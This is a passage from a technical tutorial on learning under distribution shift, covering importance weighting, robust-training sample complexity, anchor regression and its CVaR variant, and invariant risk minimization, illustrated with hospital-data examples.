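| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Classifier B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

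Pooling picks B, which is right if labels may also change but wrong if only the inputs do.

This reply to Hu and colleagues holds only if the labels are noisy and the class of classifiers is limited. If every input determines its label, $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1, the last two columns coincide, and the pooled minimizer is again the robust choice. If the class is flexible, it also contains a classifier that uses B for common cases and A for unusual ones. That classifier would beat both A and B at any new hospital with a mix of these cases, and pooled training would find it with enough data.

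### What unlabelled data from the new domain add

With unlabelled records from the new hospital, we can estimate the ratio instead of assuming a limit on it. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each source record by $\omega(x)$ and minimizes the weighted average. Under covariate shift, this average estimates the risk on the new domain. We can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source records from new ones. If we train it on equal numbers of each and it gives a record a 0.8 probability of being new, the estimated ratio for that record is $0.8/0.2=4$.

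Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky tested reweighting on a model that predicts employment from census data (*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, 2023). When people aged 25 or under were over-represented in the training data, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, no finite weights could make it resemble the general population, but training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

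Large weights increase the variance of the average even when they are correct. If the weights are unrelated to the noise in the losses, weighting multiplies that variance by $C$. With $C=5$, 10,000 source records give an estimate about as precise as 2,000 records from the new domain would. Much of the increase in variance can come from features unrelated to the label. In the example with twelve shifted features, $C$ is about 20 even if none of them helps to predict the disease.

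In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by first learning a small number $d$ of features that retain the information about the label, then estimating the ratio for those features only. Under their conditions, the excess risk shrinks as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $p$ is the number of original features and $\beta$ measures smoothness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.32 when $\beta=2$, $p=20$, $d=2$ and there are a million records. In tests on six datasets, the method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants. The gain depends on the learned features keeping all the information about the label. If they lose some, the relationship between the learned features and the label can differ between the two domains.

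### How much data robust training needs

Robust training has to estimate the worst case from a sample of size $n$. Zhou and Liu bound the excess worst-case risk, which is the learned predictor's worst-case risk minus the lowest worst-case risk in the class. For a Cressie–Read divergence of order $k$, their bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$, where $k_*=k/(k-1)$. They estimate an average to within about $1/\sqrt n$ and then take its $k_*$-th root, which makes the error larger.

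*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) notes that this is slower than the $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$ rate Duchi and Namkoong proved in 2021. They also proved that no method can improve on their rate in $n$.

| Order $k$ | Zhou and Liu | Value at $n=10{,}000$ | Duchi and Namkoong | Value at $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.22 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.046 |
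| 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.10 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.010 |
| 4 | $n^{-3/8}$ | 0.032 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.010 |

(The values leave out constants, which also depend on the radius $\rho$.)

Duchi and Namkoong's proof uses the number of predictors needed to approximate the whole class at every data point. For the 0–1 loss and rules of the form "ill if the value lies between $a$ and $b$", that number is infinite, although the VC dimension is only 2. The argument for Zhou and Liu's newer bound is that its general form doesn't use this number. However, deriving the explicit rate in the table from it does, so that rate doesn't cover these rules either.

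For the 0–1 loss, pooled training already solves the robust problem on the sample, as *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning* also points out. However, with $C=2$, keeping the worst-case error below 1% requires a pooled error below about 0.01%.

For CVaR, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives an upper bound on the excess risk that contains a factor of $1/a$. If the loss has a finite variance, the bound is proportional to

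$$\frac1a\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures the size of the class. Allowing a ratio of 10 therefore takes about 100 times as much data for the same bound, leaving the logarithm aside.

### Do real shifts change the inputs or the labels?

Importance weighting helps only if the labels given the inputs stay the same. Cai and colleagues measure how far this holds by splitting a rise in error into three parts. They can compare labels only for inputs that both domains contain, so they define a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both. Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the error at input $x$ in the source and in the new domain. Then

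$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-R_P\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]+\big(R_Q-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The middle term is the effect of changed labels, and the outer two are effects of changed inputs. For example, if the source error is 10%, the two errors on shared inputs are 15% and 25%, and the new error is 32.5%, then changed labels account for 10 points of the 22.5-percentage-point increase in error.

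*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares 45 training methods on 172 source–target pairs from eight datasets of tabular data, such as census records. The most common shifts were changes in the labels given the inputs, although machine-learning research concentrates on changes in the inputs. Robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the choice or size of the allowed set.

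Missing variables are one reason labels change. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on West Virginia data without information on education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to changed labels. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Adding a variable can turn a change in labels into a change in inputs, so the decomposition depends on which variables the data include.

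*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of the eight SALT prediction tasks, which use business records, as mainly input shifts and the other four as changes in both inputs and labels. Accuracy rose from validation to test data in six of the eight, by up to 63.4 points, which can happen when common classes become more common. The four tasks classified as involving label changes had the largest gains. But a large change in accuracy can also come from the inputs alone, so these gains are weaker evidence of label changes than a comparison on shared inputs would be.

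For images, the answer depends on which features one compares. Cai and colleagues studied a network that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. With pooled training, most of the accuracy drop came from a change in the distribution of the network's features. When they used a method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart, that part of the drop shrank, but the part due to changed labels given the features grew, and accuracy on the new images did not improve.

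When domains share no inputs, one can compare labels across pairs of nearby inputs, as described earlier. The result depends on the distance used to decide which inputs are nearby. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) adds estimates that remain accurate in high dimensions and applies the method to enzyme data and two image benchmarks.

The size of a change in inputs may indicate how much the labels can change. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects that repeated social-science experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education and similar variables didn't explain the differences in results between sites. But on a standardized scale, the change in outcomes given these variables was often smaller than the change in the variables themselves. Prediction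 intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. The sites were all meant to run the same experiment, however, and Jin and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold where, for example, one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people.

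## Linear shifts of limited size

In the regression example, a new hospital's lab machine adds an offset $d$ to every reading. Density ratios are a poor way to describe this shift because their mean square is already 55 at $d=2$. If the data follow a linear model, the risk grows only with $d^2$, and we can calculate the best predictor for any limit on the offset.

### The model and its worst case

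In the model that Kostin and colleagues study, every domain has the form

$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta^\top X+\xi.$$

Only the shift $A$ changes between domains. The coefficients $\beta$ and the joint distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ stay the same, and $A$ is independent of the noise. The two noise terms may be correlated, for example when an unrecorded factor such as smoking affects both the inputs and the disease. This is *hidden confounding*, and it keeps pooled least squares from recovering $\beta$ even with unlimited data.

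Let $\hat\beta$ be the weights of a linear predictor and $\Delta=\beta-\hat\beta$. The predictor misses $Y$ by $\Delta^\top(A+\eta)+\xi$. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of $\eta$, $\kappa$ for the covariance between $\eta$ and $\xi$, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $\xi$. Under squared loss the risk is

$$\Delta^\top\big(\Sigma+\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\big)\Delta+2\Delta^\top\kappa+\sigma^2.$$

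The allowed set contains every domain whose shift satisfies $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\preceq M$ for a chosen matrix $M$, meaning that the mean squared shift in any direction $u$ is at most $u^\top Mu$. The worst case replaces $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ by $M$, and the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is

$$\hat\beta=\beta+(\Sigma+M)^{-1}\kappa.$$

In the running example, $\beta=(1,0)$, because a wrongly calibrated machine changes the reading $X_2$ but not the disease. Suppose we know that $d^2\le M$, where $M$ is now a single number. The worst-case risk of $aX_1+bX_2$ is its source risk plus $Mb^2$:

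$$(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2+Mb^2.$$

As with pooling, $a=1-b$ is the best choice, and what remains is smallest at $b=1/(2+M)$, where it equals

$$\frac{1+M}{2+M}.$$

At $M=100$ the best worst-case risk is 0.99, compared with 25.5 for pooling. With $M=0$ the formula gives the pooled solution, and as $M$ grows without limit, the weight on $X_2$ goes to zero, leaving only $X_1$.

A wrong guess about $M$ has a moderate cost in this example:

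| Limit used in training | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk at $d=0$ | Risk at $d=2$ | Risk at $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M=0$ (pooling) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| $M=4$ | 0.167 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| $M=100$ | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| No limit ($X_1$ alone) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hospital with an offset of 10 violates the assumption $M=4$, but the predictor trained for that limit still has a risk of 3.5 there, about a seventh of the risk from pooling. The limit applies to the mean squared offset, so it also allows random offsets. For example, a machine that reads 10 too high on 1% of days and correctly on the rest has a mean squared offset of 1.

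These formulas are for squared loss, but the same weights help in the two-label version of the example. At an offset of 10, the error is about 0.5 with pooling and about 0.25 with the weights for $M=100$.

The added term $Mb^2$ is the penalty of *ridge regression*, a standard method that discourages large weights. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that if the new domain adds independent measurement errors of variance up to $\gamma$ to every input, the worst-case risk is the source risk plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared weights.

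### Learning the likely shifts from the sources

Unlabelled records from the new domain would be enough to choose $M$, because the mean square of the inputs there exceeds that of an unshifted source by exactly the mean squared shift. Without such records, we can assume, as *anchor regression* does, that new domains will shift in the same directions as the sources did, perhaps further. An *anchor* is a variable that no other variable in the model influences, such as the hospital or year a record comes from.

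With hospitals as anchors, let $\mu_e$ be a predictor's average residual (true value minus prediction) at hospital $e$, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of its residuals there. Its risk at that hospital is $\mu_e^2+\sigma_e^2$. With $w_e$ again the hospital's share of the records, anchor regression minimizes

$$\sum_e w_e\sigma_e^2+\gamma\sum_e w_e\mu_e^2.$$

For $\gamma=1$ this is the pooled risk. A higher penalty $\gamma$ puts more weight on being right on average at every hospital and less on predicting differences between patients at the same hospital.

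Suppose half of the source hospitals in the running example have an offset of 1 and the other half an offset of $-1$. The average residual is then $-b$ or $b$, and the objective becomes $(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2+\gamma b^2$. This is the worst-case risk above with $M=\gamma$. Training with $\gamma=100$ therefore protects against offsets of up to 10, although no source has an offset larger than 1.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\delta_e$ be the shift at source $e$, with the shifts averaging zero, and let $K=\sum_ew_e\delta_e\delta_e^\top$. The anchor objective equals the predictor's largest risk over all shifts $s$ with

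$$ss^\top\preceq\gamma K.$$

These shifts fill an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions where the sources differ most. Raising $\gamma$ enlarges it by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ without changing its shape.

The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model, a shift $s$ changes the average residual by $u^\top s$, where the vector $u$ depends only on the predictor. The shift therefore adds $(u^\top s)^2$ to the risk. The largest value of this term within the ellipsoid is $\gamma u^\top Ku$, which equals $\gamma\sum_ew_e\mu_e^2$ because $\mu_e=u^\top\delta_e$.

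An example from the same paper shows what the penalty does. A hidden factor $H$ affects both the input and the outcome:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A$ is 1 in half of the source data and $-1$ in the other half, and all other terms are standard normal and independent. Anchor regression gives $X$ a weight of $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. In the new domain, a fixed shift replaces $A$.

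| Penalty $\gamma$ | Weight on $X$ | Risk with no shift | Risk with a shift of 1.8 | Risk with a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (pooling) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.29 | 6.06 |
| No limit | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With $\gamma=0$, the method uses only variation within each domain. Pooling protects against shifts as large as those in the sources. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the weight approaches 1, which is the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$. Economists estimate this effect with *instrumental variables*. A weight of 1 has the same risk for every shift in $X$, but a penalty of 5 gives lower risk for all shifts smaller than about 3.5.

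The causal effect is also a poor choice if the new domain shifts something other than $X$. If the new domain raises the hidden factor by 2 and leaves $A$ at zero, the risk is 21 with the causal weight and 10.3 with the pooled one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow anchors that act on the hidden factor or the outcome. If the source domains differ in the hidden factor, the ellipsoid includes such shifts, but the method can then no longer recover the causal effect.

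The penalty also has an interpretation that doesn't require a causal model. If the anchor, the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal, each value of $\gamma$ corresponds to a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor. For example, setting $\gamma=3.84$ minimizes the 95th percentile of the risk. Anchor regression can therefore aim for low risk in most domains as well as in the worst one.

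### Rare shifts in one direction

An ellipsoid fits badly when a few sources have large shifts in a direction where most have none. To cover the rare shifts, ordinary anchor regression has to enlarge the ellipsoid in every direction. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the domains:

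$$\sum_ew_e\sigma_e^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu_e^2).$$

For $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary anchor regression.

This objective also equals a worst-case risk exactly, with the worst case taken over a union of ellipsoids of shifts. Each ellipsoid, $ss^\top\preceq\gamma\sum_eq_e\delta_e\delta_e^\top$, comes from one way of replacing the domains' shares $w_e$ with new shares $q_e$ that add up to 1, with no $q_e$ above $w_e/\alpha$. The proof applies the argument for ordinary anchor regression to each choice of shares, then takes the largest result, which is the CVaR by definition.

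If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest domain's share, the union is the convex hull of the source shifts and their negatives, enlarged by $\sqrt\gamma$. Unlike the set of mixtures of the sources, it includes domains whose shifts lie between those of the sources.

In Londschien's first example there are two inputs and two hidden factors, and the outcome is the sum of the hidden factors plus noise:

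$$X=\delta_e+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=H_1+H_2+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Common domains make up 90% of the data and have shifts of $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. Rare domains make up the other 10% and have shifts of $(0,3)$ or $(0,-3)$. The outcome noise $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 2 in the common domains and 1 in the rare ones. The hidden factors and input noise are standard normal.

The mean squared shift is 0.9 in the first direction and $0.1\times9=0.9$ in the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle of radius $\sqrt{0.9\gamma}$. It reaches $(0,3)$ only if $\gamma\ge10$, and then it also includes shifts of 3 in the first direction, although no source shifts by more than 1 in that direction. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new method can put all the weight on the rare domains, so its set includes $(0,3)$ with $\gamma=1$. This set is a diamond whose corners are the four source shifts.

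| Method | Weights on the two inputs | Risk in common domains | Risk in rare domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Min-max training over domains | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=10$ | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The new method has a lower risk than the old one in both kinds of domain. Changing the penalty would not fix this, because the old method's risk in the rare domains is at least 2.69 for every $\gamma$. Min-max training barely differs from pooling here because it again gives extra weight to noisy domains. The CVaR penalty avoids this because it contains only the squared mean residuals.

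The guarantee doesn't apply directly to each source domain, because it assumes that a new domain has the average noise of the sources. In this example, the guaranteed upper bound on risk is 3.35, but the risk in the common domains is 3.45, because their noise variance is 2 and the average is 1.9. Min-max training is still the right method if the goal is to minimize the risk, including noise, in the worst source domain.

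The advantage disappears when the shifts follow a normal distribution or any other distribution with elliptical contours. Londschien proves that the new method then gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with a larger penalty. Estimating from the tail only adds variance in this case. For a single normal shift and $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is 4.4 times as large.

Small domains can also bias the method. With $n_e$ records from a domain, the estimated squared mean residual is too high by $\sigma_e^2/n_e$ on average. For ten records and a residual variance of 2, the excess is 0.2, more than the true value of 0.17 for the CVaR predictor in the example above. The tail may then consist of small or noisy domains that haven't shifted. Subtracting an estimate of the excess fixes this but makes the problem nonconvex and harder to solve. In simulations of three examples, a smaller $\alpha$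 lowered the typical risk once there were at least 1,000 records.

Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of the total fare from distance, duration, time of day and similar inputs, with the 261 pickup zones as domains. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average risk over the worst 10% of zones, while the mean risk stayed about the same. This happened with a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model.

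The comparison matched settings by their mean risk on the April trips. So it shows that better trade-offs exist, but a taxi company in July 2019 couldn't have used it to pick $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The test also evaluates a shift to a new period more than a shift to new places.

### Shifts in directions that no source shows

Anchor regression can't help in the original running example, where every source has $d=0$. The average residual of any linear predictor is then zero at every source hospital, so the penalty term vanishes and anchor regression returns the pooled solution for every $\gamma$. We obtained the robust weight $1/(2+M)$ only because we knew that calibration doesn't affect the disease, which we can't learn from the source data.

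One source hospital with a different offset would supply this information. Suppose a hospital's $X_2$ readings are 2 higher on average than elsewhere, while $X_1$ and disease severity have the same averages. If $X_2$ had a coefficient $\beta_2$, average severity would differ by $2\beta_2$, so $\beta_2$ must be 0. This assumes, as the model does, that domains differ only through shifts in the inputs. If the hospital also treats sicker patients for some unrelated reason, the calculation wrongly attributes the difference in severity to $X_2$.

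In general, comparing the sources reveals $\beta$ only along the directions in which they shift. Kostin and colleagues point out that the number of domains needed to protect against arbitrary shifts is therefore on the order of the number of inputs. If the sources differ only in their averages, each shifted domain adds at most one direction, so a model with 100 inputs needs 100 shifted domains and an unshifted one for comparison.

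When the new domain shifts in an unseen direction, the worst-case risk is only *partially identified*: the source data narrow it down to a range of values. In the running example, suppose all we know about $\beta$ is that its length is at most 1, and that $X_2$ shifts by up to 2 in the new domain. The pooled predictor, with its weight of 1/2 on $X_2$, has a worst-case risk of

$$\tfrac12+4\big(\beta_2-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

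This is 0.5 if $\beta_2=1/2$, 1.5 if $\beta_2=0$, and 9.5 if $\beta_2=-1$. All three cases produce the same source data.

Kostin and colleagues therefore also take the worst case over every $\beta$ that fits the sources. Without a limit on the length of $\beta$ this can be infinite, so they assume a limit $C$. Let $\beta_S$ be the part of $\beta$ that the sources reveal, and $C_0=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta_S\|^2}$ the largest possible length of the rest. Let $P_0$ be an unshifted source, $\gamma M_S$ the limit on shifts in seen directions, and $m$ the limit on the squared shift in unseen ones. The worst-case risk is

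$$R_{P_0}(\hat\beta)+\gamma(\beta_S-\hat\beta)^\top M_S(\beta_S-\hat\beta)+m\big(C_0+\|\hat\beta_N\|\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_N$ is the part of the predictor's weights that lies in the unseen directions of the new shift. The last term is largest when the true coefficients point the opposite way from the predictor's.

For the running example with $C=1$, the worst-case risks are as follows.

| Limit on the squared shift in $X_2$ | Pooling or anchor regression | $X_1$ alone | Best possible | Best if we know $\beta_2=0$ |
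|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 1.1 | 0.714 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 225.5 | 101 | 101 | 0.99 |

When the limit is 1 or more, the best predictor ignores $X_2$. Its risk still grows without bound, because the shift may change the disease in a way not seen in any source. In the last column, we know that the shift doesn't do this, and the risk stays below 1.

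For large unseen shifts, the lowest achievable risk grows as $C_0^2m$. The risk of pooling and of anchor regression grows as $(C_0+\|\hat\beta_N\|)^2m$, which is faster unless their weights in the unseen directions are zero. In the example, the coefficients of $m$ are 1 and 2.25. Raising the penalty $\gamma$ doesn't generally remove the difference, because the penalty acts only on the directions in which the sources shifted.

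Pooled least squares is close to optimal when the unseen shifts are small and the seen ones are no larger than in the sources. In the table's first row, its risk is within 2% of the best possible. When the unseen shifts are small but the seen ones are larger than in the sources, anchor regression with the right penalty is close to optimal. Pooling also comes close in relative terms when we know very little about $\beta$. With $C=10$ and a limit of 1, its worst-case risk is 110.75 and the best possible is 101, but both are too large to guarantee much.

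Anchor regression can even do worse than pooling. Suppose again that half the source hospitals have an offset of 1 and half an offset of $-1$. Pooling gives weights of 2/3 to $X_1$ and 1/3 to $X_2$. Anchor regression with $\gamma=100$ protects against changes in the offset by relying almost entirely on $X_1$, which makes it more vulnerable to shifts in $X_1$. If a new hospital has a well-calibrated lab machine but records $X_1$ as 3 too high, the risk is 4.6 for pooling and 9.8 for anchor regression.

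### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues tested several methods on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells. In some of the cells, biologists had suppressed one gene. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 target genes from that of the three genes most closely related to it.

Each training set contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from suppression of the other two input genes, which was absent from training, and the rest came from the same kind of suppression as in training. To vary the size of the shift, the experimenters used the 10% of suppressed cells closest to the normal activity level, then larger fractions up to 90%.

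They compared pooled least squares with four other methods: anchor regression; DRIG, which extends anchor regression to changes in the variance of the inputs; invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs whose relation to the target is stable; and their own method, which minimizes the worst-case risk over both the shift and the unknown part of $\beta$. They set the penalty to 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and their own method, and set $C_0$ to 1.

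When the test cells showed only the kind of shift seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error. With any share of unseen shifts, both did worse than pooled least squares, and the new method had the lowest error. Its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became larger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose significantly. Across all settings, mean squared errors ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

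The results match the theory's ranking of the methods, even though suppressing a gene need not act like a simple additive shift. They are weaker evidence for the particular formula. The new method shrinks the weights in every direction that the 20 suppressed cells didn't reveal. Ridge regression also shrinks weights but wasn't among the methods compared, so some of the improvement might come from shrinkage alone.

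## Features that stay stable across domains

Anchor regression limits how far the inputs can shift. Another approach sets no such limit but assumes that some features, called *invariant features*, keep the same relation to the label in every allowed domain. Changes in the other features can't affect a predictor that uses only the invariant ones.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the invariant features and $r(\phi)$ for the predictor's expected loss on a data point that has them. Because the relation to the label never changes, $r$ is the same function in every domain, and

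$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_Q[r(\phi(x))]\le\sup_\phi r(\phi).$$

Suppose a classifier based on such features errs on 5% of clear cases and 30% of borderline ones. If 20% of the source patients are borderline, its source error is 10%. At a new hospital its error is at most 30%, which occurs if every patient there is borderline. If the distribution of $\phi$ is also the same in every domain, so is the risk, and the worst-case gap is zero. In that case, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the best invariant one, provided $U$ includes a domain in which the other features are pure noise.

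The guarantee comes with higher risk on the source domains. In the running regression example, $X_1$ alone has a risk of 1 on those domains, while the pooled predictor has a risk of 0.5. The learner also has to identify the invariant features.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose to look for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) chooses a feature map $\phi$ and a classifier $w$ by

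$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_iR_{P_i}(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_{P_i}(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{for every source } i.$$

This problem is hard to solve, because checking each candidate $\phi$ requires solving another optimization problem for every source. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the predictor's output by a number $c$ and penalizes any source where a value other than $c=1$ would be better:

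$$\min_f\sum_i\Big[R_{P_i}(f)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dc}R_{P_i}(c f)\Big|_{c=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the running example, all source hospitals were alike. Now let them differ in the variance $s$ of both $X_1$ and the noise $e$. For the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the derivative in the penalty is zero when

$$s\,\big[(a+b)(1-a-b)+b(1-b)\big]=b^2.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $s$, so the equation can hold for two different values of $s$ only if both sides are zero. That requires $b=0$, and then $a$ is 0 or 1. Setting $a=0$ predicts the same value for everyone and has the higher risk, so two source hospitals are enough for IRM with a large penalty to select $X_1$. Pooled training on the same data would put most of the weight on $X_2$ if the variances were large, since the best weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 at $s=10$ and 20/21 at $s=20$.

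Two source domains also helped on Colored MNIST, the digit benchmark with misleading colours. Arjovsky and colleagues raised test accuracy from 17.1% with pooling to 66.9% with IRM. Accuracy in the training domains fell from 87.4% to 70.8%, as expected when a network gives up a useful cue. A network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tests variants of the benchmark in which colour is the stable feature instead of the digit, and finds that IRMv1 fails most clearly there.

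For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the sources carries over to all allowed domains if the sources are sufficiently different and there are more than $d-r+d/r$ of them, where $d$ is the number of input variables and $r$ is the rank of the feature map. They have no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

### How many source domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what happens with fewer sources. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, with the same probabilities everywhere. Given the label, the invariant features are normal with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The $d_s$ spurious features are normal with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$. The learner sees an invertible function of all these features and has unlimited data from $k$ sources. If that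 function is linear:

- When $k>d_s$, and two further conditions hold, every linear feature map that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- When $k\le d_s$, and the means $\mu_i$ are linearly independent, some feature map satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has lower source risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

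Suppose two spurious features have means $(2,0)$ in one source and $(0,1)$ in another, with all variances equal to 1. The combination $(z_1+2z_2)/\sqrt5$ has mean $0.89y$ in both sources, so it looks stable, and a classifier based on it errs on 19% of cases. An invariant feature with mean $0.5y$ and variance 1 has an error of 31%. In a new domain with mean $(-2,0)$, the classifier based on the combination errs on 81% of cases. A third source with mean $(1,1)$ would show that the combination is unstable, because its mean there is $1.34y$.

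The two further conditions for the positive result concern sources whose mean is a linear combination of the others, $\mu_j=\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i$. The coefficients must not add up to 1, and the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\sigma_i^2}{1-\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

must differ between at least two sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the conditions mild, but the second one fails whenever $k=d_s+1$ and the means span the space of spurious features. The means then satisfy only one linear relation, $\sum_ic_i\mu_i=0$, and the ratio equals $\sum_ic_i\sigma_i^2/\sum_ic_i$ for every source.

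In general, the guarantee that IRM uses only invariant features needs $d_s+2$ sources, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious features, although $d_s+1$ are enough if the variances are equal across sources. For example, suppose the invariant feature $z_c$ has mean $y$ and variance 1, and a single spurious feature $z_s$ has mean $y$ and variance 1 in the first source but mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the second. For the combination $2.414z_c+z_s$, the mean is half the variance in both sources, so the same classifier is optimal in both. Its errors of 9.6% and 6.9% are lower than the 15.9% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM selects it. In a new domain where $z_s$ has mean $-5y$ and variance 1, this classifier's error is 84%.

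Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label didn't change. When the test data reversed that relation, IRM with up to six sources failed as badly as pooling, except in occasional runs with exactly six. With more than six, it did far better. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the pooled solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty and the learning rate.

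Nobody knows how many spurious features a set of hospital images contains, but it could easily exceed the number of hospitals.

When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even many sources may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the source data and behaves like the pooled predictor everywhere else. With source variances of 1, the share of training data on which it uses spurious features is at most

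$$p=e^{-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8}$$

for any chosen $\epsilon>1$, and its IRM penalty is of order $p^2$. For 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about 0.000004, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the problem.

The new domain counts as far away if its spurious mean lies at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ from every source mean and from the negative of each. The predictor then agrees with the pooled one on all but a share

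$$q=\frac{2k}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the new data. With ten sources and $\delta=2.5$, $q$ is below 1%, and the required distance is about 3.9 standard deviations per feature. If the new domain also reverses the spurious relations strongly enough, and the pooled classifier's weights suit every source reasonably well, the error exceeds $0.975-q$, or about 97%. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and almost satisfies the IRM objective. It doesn't prove that training would find it.

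### Limiting how fast variation can grow

Real features are rarely exactly invariant across domains, so Ye and colleagues measure how much a feature varies. They assume that a feature with little variation across the source domains also varies little across all allowed domains.

Let $\rho$ be a distance between distributions, such as *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The *variation* of a one-dimensional feature $\phi$ over a set of domains $D$ is

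$$V(\phi,D)=\max_y\sup_{P,P'\in D}\rho\big(P(\phi\mid y),P'(\phi\mid y)\big).$$

Its *informativeness* $I(\phi,D)$ is the average, over all pairs of different labels $y$ and $y'$, of

$$\min_{P\in D}\rho\big(P(\phi\mid y),P(\phi\mid y')\big).$$

Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at one hospital, and for 85% and 12% at another. The test's variation is 0.05, the larger of the two differences between hospitals. Its informativeness is 0.73, the smaller of the two differences between ill and healthy patients.

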